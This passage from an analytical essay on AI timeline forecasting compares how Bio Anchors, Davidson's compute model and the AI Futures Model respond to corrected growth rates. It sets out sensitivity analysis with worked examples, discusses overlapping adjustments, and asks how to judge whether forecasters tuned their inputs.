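The update also includes scenarios that vary several assumptions at once, and its headline date of about 2030 is their average.

| Scenario | Research tasks automated in 2024 | OOMs from 1% to 100% | Growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | Continues at current rates | 2026 |
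| Central | 2.5% | 6 | Slows moderately | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | Slows to 1.5x a year each for compute and algorithms | 2035 |

The aggressive scenario has failed, because in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still could not complete, without help, more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The central scenario, in which at least 20% of AI research is automated by the end of 2026, has done better. Kwa's range for January 2026 was already 25% to 50%, although his figures are guesses too and use a slightly different definition of a task.

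### Why the separate shifts do not add up

In the update, measured growth alone saves about six years and the lower requirement alone saves eight, but together they save only about 12. The crossing formula explains the overlap. Suppose a forecaster reduces the gap from D1 to D2 orders of magnitude and raises yearly growth from g1 to g2. The sum of the two separate savings exceeds the joint saving by

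overlap = (D1 − D2) × (1/g1 − 1/g2)

Faster growth saves time on every order of magnitude in the gap, including those that the lower requirement removes. Adding the separate savings double-counts the time faster growth would have saved on the removed orders of magnitude.

With constant growth of 2.5x and 12x a year, and a requirement 3.7 orders of magnitude lower, the overlap would be almost six years. In Davidson's model it is only about two, probably because growth there isn't constant. The model limits the largest training run to 10% of the world's AI computing power, and faster growth reaches that limit sooner. Growth is then slow over the last orders of magnitude before 10^36, so removing them saves six years even after the correction to growth, compared with less than three and a half at a steady 12x a year.

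Changes that delay the date, by contrast, have a combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the simplified version of the tournament rerun, the superforecasters' chip-price forecasts alone delay the date by 12 years and their spending forecasts alone delay it by 21, but the two together delay it by 39. When chips improve slowly, slow growth in spending holds back total compute for more years. Adding up the separate effects therefore overstates how much a set of optimistic changes brings the date forward and understates how much a set of pessimistic changes delays it.

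How much of the error in a forecast date is due to one input depends on the order in which the inputs are corrected. Using measured growth makes the date about six years earlier if the forecaster corrects growth first, and between three and four years earlier if the requirement has already been lowered. The update attributes about half of its change to growth, which is accurate only as a rough average of the two orders.

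### Whether one correction would have been enough

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander claims that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to the dates people now expect. His growth figures differ from those in the 2025 update, which affects how much of the forecast's error is attributed to that estimate.

| | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
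|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, assumed by Cotra and Davidson | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x |
| 2025 update, assumed by Davidson | about 2x | about 1.25x | 2.5x |
| Alexander, measured | 3.6x | 3x | 10.7x |
| 2025 update, measured | about 4x | 3x | about 12x |

The measured rates of 12x and 10.7x a year nearly agree. The first is only 5% faster on a logarithmic scale, and the whole difference is in physical compute. Alexander uses 3.6x for both the assumed growth of effective compute and the measured growth of physical compute.

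The assumed rates differ more. The update's 2.5x is the rate for the early years of Davidson's interactive model, when chips hardly get cheaper. A normal yearly fall in chip prices would account for most of the gap between 2.5x and 3.6x. Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 also come to 2.5x. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms make up about three-quarters of the underestimate with Alexander's figures and a little over half with the update's.

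We can test his claim with the simplified version of Bio Anchors. In the next table, correcting algorithms means that they improve 3x a year from 2020. Correcting physical compute means that spending grows 3.5x a year from 2025 until it reaches Cotra's cap, while chips improve 1.49x a year.

| Correction | With Cotra's 1,000x limit on algorithms | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2052 | 2046 |
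| Physical compute only | 2044 | 2042 |
| Algorithms only | 2052 | 2034 |
| Both | 2044 | 2031 |

Alexander is right if the limit on algorithmic progress is also removed. Correcting the algorithmic rate and removing the limit together move the date to 2034, three years from the date with all inputs corrected, while correcting only physical compute leaves it in the 2040s. If the limit stays, correcting the algorithmic rate doesn't change the date.

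Davidson's model supports him less. Alexander reports that John Crox reran it with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030. This seems to be the update described above, in which Epoch AI's growth rates by themselves bring the date only to late 2034. The earlier dates also depend on the lower requirement, which came from a guess about how much research AI could automate. Correcting the growth rate for algorithms but not for physical compute would have left the date later than 2034.

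TAI has not arrived, so we can say only that a rerun giving 2030 now agrees with other current forecasts. Several of those forecasts use the same growth measurements, and some use the same model.

Alexander regrets that Cotra gave single values, without ranges, to inputs such as the algorithmic rate. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, who made this criticism about two years after the report and also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. Alexander suggests that with ranges, a formal sensitivity analysis would have identified the crucial inputs. But it might well have missed the algorithmic rate, because an analyst who varied the rate and held the limit fixed would have seen the median barely move, much as Hadshar did, and could have concluded that the rate was unimportant. The 18-year difference between 2052 and 2034 appears only when the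 rate and the limit are varied together.

A reader of the essay suspected that a correct algorithmic rate would not have helped, because Cotra would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The reader cited her 2022 revision, which moved the median ten years without simply raising that rate. Alexander answered that she had little choice about the rate, since only one study of the kind existed in 2020. That is a fair defence of the rate, but no study constrained the limit or the weights on the anchors. Another forecaster recalled setting each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value that seemed right at the time and getting a median of about 2030.

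## How to judge whether an adjustment is reasonable

Two people can put different numbers into the same spreadsheet and get dates decades apart. Sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs to see how far the output moves, shows which of their disagreements matter but not whose numbers are better. To judge that, a reader has to look at how each forecaster arrived at their adjustments.

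### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input and keep the rest fixed. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo had assumed that the growth rate of time horizons increases over time. When he assumed steady exponential growth instead, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which seems to fit the recent data, even steady growth gave 2030.

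Kokotajlo then doubted his own test. If the trend is steady, a given time horizon means something different from what he had assumed, so he should probably also change the length he requires.

The effect of one input can also depend on the value of another, as with Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and her limit on the total gain from it. In the simplified version of Bio Anchors, the forecast date is 2052 at either rate if the limit is kept. Removing only the limit moves the date to 2046, and changing the rate as well moves it to 2034.

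### Sampling all the inputs together

An analyst can instead draw random values for all the uncertain inputs at once, many times, as the Direct Approach does. The analyst can then estimate what share of the variance in the dates (their average squared distance from the mean) comes from each input.

Suppose the slow and fast rates are equally likely, and the limit is equally likely to hold or not. The four dates above (2052, 2052, 2046 and 2034) then have a mean of 2046 and a variance of 54. Averaging over the two rates gives 2052 with the limit and 2040 without it, so the limit alone accounts for 36 of the 54, or two-thirds. Averaging over the limit gives 2049 at the slow rate and 2043 at the fast one, so the rate alone accounts for 9, or one-sixth. The interaction between the two accounts for the remaining sixth. An analyst deciding whether an input can safely be left fixed should count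 its interactions, which here doubles the rate's share to a third.

Inputs that depend on each other need to vary together. For example, the AI Futures Model links how quickly AI improves at coding to how quickly it improves at research taste. In 17% of all its runs, research taste alone could make each doubling of AI's help with research take less than 70% as long as the one before. The same is true of 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

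### Hobbhahn's criticism of the fixed rates

Bio Anchors used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but single values for the rates at which algorithms and chips improve. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn argued that this made the model overconfident. He also changed several inputs and reran the model. The table compares three sets of his values with Cotra's.

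| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | His aggressive case | His personal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Years for compute per dollar to double | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Model's computation compared with the brain's | 10x | 0.3x | 0.1x | 0.6x |
| Weight on the evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
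| Median year | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

His best guess for algorithms is close to the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured, and it omits most of Cotra's lengthening of that time. This means algorithms improve by 1.5x to 1.7x a year, still well below the later estimates of about 3x for language models. The smaller model departs further from Cotra. It cuts the neural-network requirements by about 2.7 orders of magnitude, equivalent to about five years of growth at 3.6x a year, and it rests on his judgment that human brains learn under constraints that machines don't have.

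Hobbhahn's own version still used single values for the rates, so he widened his personal forecast by hand.

### How much a fixed growth rate hides

The crossing formula, t = D/g, shows what the model left out. Taking logarithms gives

log t = log D − log g

If errors in the gap D and the growth rate g are independent, the variance of log t is the sum of the variances of log D and log g. For moderate uncertainty, the standard deviation of an input's natural logarithm is roughly its relative spread, meaning its standard deviation divided by its central value. With a relative spread of 1/3 in D and 0.3 in g,

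variance of log t = (1/3)² + 0.3² = 0.111 + 0.090 = 0.201

Growth (g) accounts for 0.090 of the total variance of 0.201, or about 45%. If the forecaster fixes g, that part disappears, and the analysis attributes all the remaining variance to the gap.

The next table applies these spreads to a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and growth of 3.6x a year. Growth then has about a two-thirds chance of being between 2.6x and 5.6x a year.

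| | Growth fixed | Growth uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Median crossing time | 21.6 years | 21.6 years |
| 10th percentile | 14.1 years | 12.2 years |
| 90th percentile | 33.1 years | 38.4 years |
| Chance of crossing within 10 years | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of taking more than 40 years | 3% | 8% |

The median stays the same, but the chance of a crossing within ten years rises fourfold. A forecaster who looks only at the median may therefore not notice the missing uncertainty.

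Giving the growth rate g a range helps only if the range is wide enough. The measured growth of 10.7x a year is two standard deviations above the centre of the range used here. If the forecaster had been more certain and given g a spread of 0.1, it would have accounted for 8% of the variance and looked unimportant. An input's share of the variance measures how unsure the forecaster is about it, so the share can be small even when the estimate is wrong.

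The spread of log t also depends on the correlation between the gap D and growth g. Cotra allowed larger algorithmic gains for anchors with higher requirements, so in her model a larger gap tends to go with more growth. A correlation of 0.5 would give a spread of 0.32, slightly less than with growth fixed. But faster algorithmic progress in recent years implies a smaller remaining gap and, if it continues, faster growth, which would push the correlation the other way. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the spread to 0.55.

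### Questions to ask about an adjustment

An adjustment is best supported when it is based on a measurement of the same quantity in the most advanced systems, because trends on older or easier tasks may not carry over. Hobbhahn's one change that moved his dates later was to assume slower progress in chips. He withdrew it in December 2023 because he had based it on performance at a higher numerical precision than AI developers normally use. Progress was faster with the number formats and specialised circuits they do use.

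A similar mismatch may affect time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, correcting for a factor of 33 delays a forecast by only about 20 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the extrapolated growth rate is also wrong, and the delay is longer for milestones that are further away.

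*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a related objection to the forecasts that followed METR's study of Anthropic. METR measured the acceleration of AI research, but AI that outperforms experts in every field might also need data from those fields, which faster AI research would not necessarily supply.

It also helps to ask whether the same argument would seem convincing if it supported the opposite conclusion. People look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike, so a forecaster can have a decent reason for every change and still end up with a biased set of changes. Hobbhahn says that he collected his disagreements with Bio Anchors before seeing what date they implied, and that he would have published a later date if they had pointed to one. Kokotajlo declined to use an argument that would have supported his preferred curve. METR's time horizons had grown faster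 since 2024, as his theory of ever-faster growth would predict, but progress had also sped up on other benchmarks to which the theory doesn't apply. He thought a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning was the more likely cause.

The forecaster should decide how large a change to make before seeing the date it produces. Most untested inputs have a wide range of defensible values, and someone who can see the output can keep adjusting them until it looks right. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder gave similar dates. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they disclosed that Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model before setting some of his. For his forecast, the agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if he had chosen blind.

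Linked inputs, such as Cotra's rate and limit, have to change together. If a forecaster changes one and leaves the other at a value chosen for the old assumption, the result depends on a combination of inputs that nobody expects.

The opposite mistake is to use one piece of evidence twice. The recent rise in time horizons could justify a shorter doubling time or a curve that bends upward more sharply, but using it for both exaggerates its effect. In the April 2026 revision by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time and lowered the time horizon he required. If Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him because of its skill at long tasks, he counted some of the same evidence twice.

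Finally, a good adjustment implies a prediction that people can check within a year or two. Otherwise, a mistake can go unnoticed until the forecast date. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a bit less than 20, but she raised her guess because recent progress might be faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five for its predecessor less than three months earlier. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, but she still concluded from it that she had been too cautious.

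The scenario *AI 2027* was also specific enough to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo initially estimated that progress was moving at 65% of the pace it predicted. If that pace continued, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

### Three adjustments

The table applies these questions to Cotra's lengthening of the algorithmic halving times, the guess in the 2025 update of Davidson's model that AI could automate 2.5% of AI research, and Lifland's shift of his median from late 2030 to mid-2032.

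| Question | Cotra's longer halving times | The 2.5% guess | Lifland's later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it rest on a measurement of the same quantity at the frontier? | No | Partly | No |
| Would the argument have been accepted if it moved the date the other way? | Doubtful | It could hardly have done so | Doubtful |
| Was its size fixed before the date was seen? | Unknown | Unknown, but the date depends little on it | No |
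| Are linked inputs moved together? | Yes | Not fully | Partly |
| Is anything counted twice? | Probably not | No | Possibly |
| Can it be checked within two years? | Partly | Yes | Only indirectly |

Cotra had reason to expect slower progress on a transformative model than on image recognition. But the study she used also contained reasons to shorten the halving time, such as faster progress in translation. She mentioned that some readers would want to shorten it, yet she lengthened it for every anchor.

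She did treat linked inputs consistently, by matching the rate and the limit to each anchor's requirement. She also probably didn't count the difficulty of TAI twice, because the requirement is the amount of compute TAI would take today and the halving time measures how fast that amount falls.

Cotra's decision to assume slower algorithmic progress than Hernandez and Brown measured caused less error than its reputation suggests. If physical compute grows about 2.8x a year and algorithmic progress has no limit, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at her overall rate of algorithmic progress, 18 years at the rate Hernandez and Brown measured, and 13 years at 3x a year. Her adjustment therefore added about three and a half years. The other five came from relying on a study of image recognition, so a forecaster who used the published rate unadjusted would still have been wrong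 by more than her adjustment added.

The 2.5% guess looks more arbitrary but is more reasonable. Its main evidence, METR's test of research engineering, covers the relevant kind of work at the frontier, although doing well on tasks lasting a few hours is not the same as automating a share of a researcher's job. The exact percentage has little effect on the forecast date, so it would be hard to choose a percentage to get a preferred date. The update also did not count fast growth twice. It calculated the new requirement from the estimated compute of existing systems, so the date those systems appeared had no separate effect.

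The update is weak because the evidence could hardly have moved the date later. Davidson's original settings already implied no automation in 2024, so finding any would bring the date forward, and finding none would only confirm the settings. The update also shifted his whole curve based on evidence about the easiest tasks. It did include predictions that people could check soon. AI would be able to automate about 10% of AI research by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027. Checking these properly requires an agreed way to count tasks, because OpenAI's figures for unaided research tasks and Google DeepMind's for code changes give very different impressions.

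### Adjustments made outside a model

Lifland adjusted the model's output instead of its inputs. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he gives two main reasons. The model might contain unknown mistakes, and a shortage of training data, which it doesn't represent separately, could slow progress. Together, these add a little over a year and a half to the model's forecast, or about a third of the time that remained in it.

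He supports this with a precedent. The model behind *AI 2027* had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he had chosen 2030 to allow for unknown errors. By December 2025, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. No superhuman coder had arrived by then, so he was judging the old adjustment mostly by a new model, which he and his colleagues had rebuilt in ways that made the dates later. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so even the unadjusted date now seems late to them.

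A margin for unknown errors should shrink when the forecaster finds and corrects some of them. Otherwise the forecaster moves the predicted date later twice for the same errors, once by correcting the model and again by applying the margin. Lifland says he used a smaller margin this time because the new model was better tested. That change is in the right direction, though he had no way to calculate how large it should be.

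He also had to adjust related results separately. He raised the chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model ignores AI's help in designing and producing chips. The model links early dates to fast takeoffs, and moving the Automated Coder later while speeding up the next stage partly undoes that link. That may be justified, since Kokotajlo also doubts the link and suspects that a late start would leave huge amounts of computing power ready for the first system that could use it.

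Kokotajlo moved his own dates back by one year, citing caution. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates. Readers can't evaluate that information, so they should give it less weight than he does. Hobbhahn's personal median was five years later than his best guess for the model, partly to allow for wars, pandemics and economic crises. The direction of that adjustment is at least clear, because none of these events is likely to speed up AI much.

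### Whether forecasters tune their inputs

Some critics of Bio Anchors suspect that an organisation that pays for a long report on a strange subject tends to get a respectable answer, even if everyone involved is sincere. On this view, correcting one of Cotra's inputs would only have led her to adjust another.

The suspicion that a forecast was tuned can explain almost any result, because tuning could produce either a stable forecast or one that moves with opinion. The suspicion is useful only if tuning would produce some result that honest forecasting would not.

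The tournament in Hadshar offers some evidence that Cotra did not tune her growth rates towards a late, respectable date. The superforecasters answered a separate question about each input, and Hadshar combined their answers only afterwards. If Cotra had chosen slow growth rates to reach such a date, people answering the questions separately should have chosen faster ones. Their inputs instead gave a much later median. This comparison does not test the requirement, and the superforecasters may have shared the same general caution about AI.

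Another test would compare many forecasters who use the same model. A researcher could pair each person's gap with every other person's growth rate, calculate the resulting dates, and compare their spread with that of the published forecasts. With the spreads in the example above, the mixed pairs should give log t a spread of about 0.45. If the published forecasts had a spread of only 0.2, large gaps would have to go with fast growth at a correlation of about 0.8. Some correlation could be legitimate, as it was in Cotra's treatment of algorithms, but forecasters would need to give a reason for it, as she did.

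Revisions are also informative, because forecasters who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, including him, had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public did worst. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, expecting within six months what took six to 18.

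Forecasts may all err in the same direction because people adjust them towards a respectable answer, or because a single development, such as the success of reinforcement learning, surprised everyone. To distinguish between these explanations, forecasters could record their inputs before anyone calculates a date, then publish the first result and any later changes. If the changes usually moved unusual dates towards the consensus, that would be good evidence of tuning.

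### When to distrust the whole model

The superforecasters trusted Bio Anchors much less than their inputs alone would suggest. With those inputs, the model gives a probability of enough compute for TAI that is about nine times the probability they gave to explosive economic growth by 2070.

A reduction this large could be reasonable. A company might be able to afford the training run and still lack the data or the method, or regulation and physical bottlenecks might hold back growth. But justifying the reduction requires naming specific obstacles and estimating how likely each one is.

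The experts and superforecasters in the tournament gave similar values for the inputs to Cotra's model, but the experts' median chance of explosive growth by 2100 was 19%, compared with 2.75% for the superforecasters in the main part of the tournament. Better data on chips or algorithms would therefore do little to narrow the gap. To narrow it, the two groups would need to compare their views on the compute requirement and on what happens after someone trains the AI.

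A forecaster should also trust a model less when something happens that it considered very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that he and his colleagues inferred from METR's study. Suppose a forecaster had put 80% of their trust in that model, and 20% in an alternative that gave the acceleration a 30% chance. The model's weight should then fall to

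(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 35%

Uncertainty about METR's estimate would make the loss of trust smaller. The AI Futures Project discarded the runs that don't match the new evidence, which improves the choice of inputs within the model but doesn't account for this loss of trust.

An extrapolation also deserves less trust the further it extends beyond its data. The AI Futures forecasters mention a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. Time-horizon data began in 2019, so at the end of 2025 the rule supported extending the trend into the early 2030s. The forecasters run their simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but say that the simulations become more likely to depart greatly from reality as time goes on.

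Eliezer Yudkowsky would go further and discard models like Bio Anchors altogether. The best argument for doing so is that one very uncertain input can make the whole estimate just as uncertain. If a calculation multiplies five numbers, each uncertain by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is uncertain by a factor of about five. Such rough estimates are often useful. But if one of the five is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, the product is too, however carefully the other four are measured. Bio Anchors contains at least one such number, the horizon length, and averaging several guesses about it helps only if some of them carry information about its true value.

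Yudkowsky also argued for an earlier date without needing an estimate of the compute requirement. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he argued that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. Both possibilities lead to earlier AI, and he was right about that direction.

Unlike his argument, Bio Anchors provided a way to estimate how much earlier, and to work out how a new measurement should change the answer. When better data on growth arrived, other people put them into Cotra's and Davidson's models, got dates around 2030, and could see which inputs had been wrong. Discarding the model would have meant losing this way to correct the forecast. Alexander treats such forecasts as "small updates useful for resolving near-total uncertainty into merely partial uncertainty", which seems about right. A model with an unmeasured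 requirement shouldn't outweigh direct evidence about what AI can do, but it is better than having no way to connect growth in compute with a date.

### Why uncertainty widens a forecast in both directions

People often respond to a flawed forecast by assuming that the event is further away. Alexander criticises this reasoning, since an unreliable model's date could just as easily be too late as too early. In the example with D and g, allowing for uncertainty about growth raised both the chance of a crossing within ten years and the chance of one after forty.

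The effect is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale but not in years. The 10th percentile moved two years earlier and the 90th moved five years later, so the average crossing time rose by about a year while the median stayed the same. Uncertainty alone can therefore justify a longer late tail, but to move the median, a forecaster needs some reason to think the unknown errors are mostly in one direction.

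There are reasons to move a forecast both later and earlier. Steps the model leaves out, such as collecting data or fixing failures, usually add time, while help it leaves out, such as a better training method or AI's contribution to chip design, saves time. Todd's comparison suggests that when recent forecasts were wrong, they mostly gave dates that were too late, but it covers only 18 months, during a boom.

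Lifland's later 90th percentile is easier to defend than his later median. He moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, and general doubt about the model is enough to justify that change. Moving the median later depends on the model's unknown errors making its forecast too early more often than too late, and the evidence from 2026 has mostly pointed the other way. Kokotajlo also moved his median later, but he widened his forecast at both ends, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.
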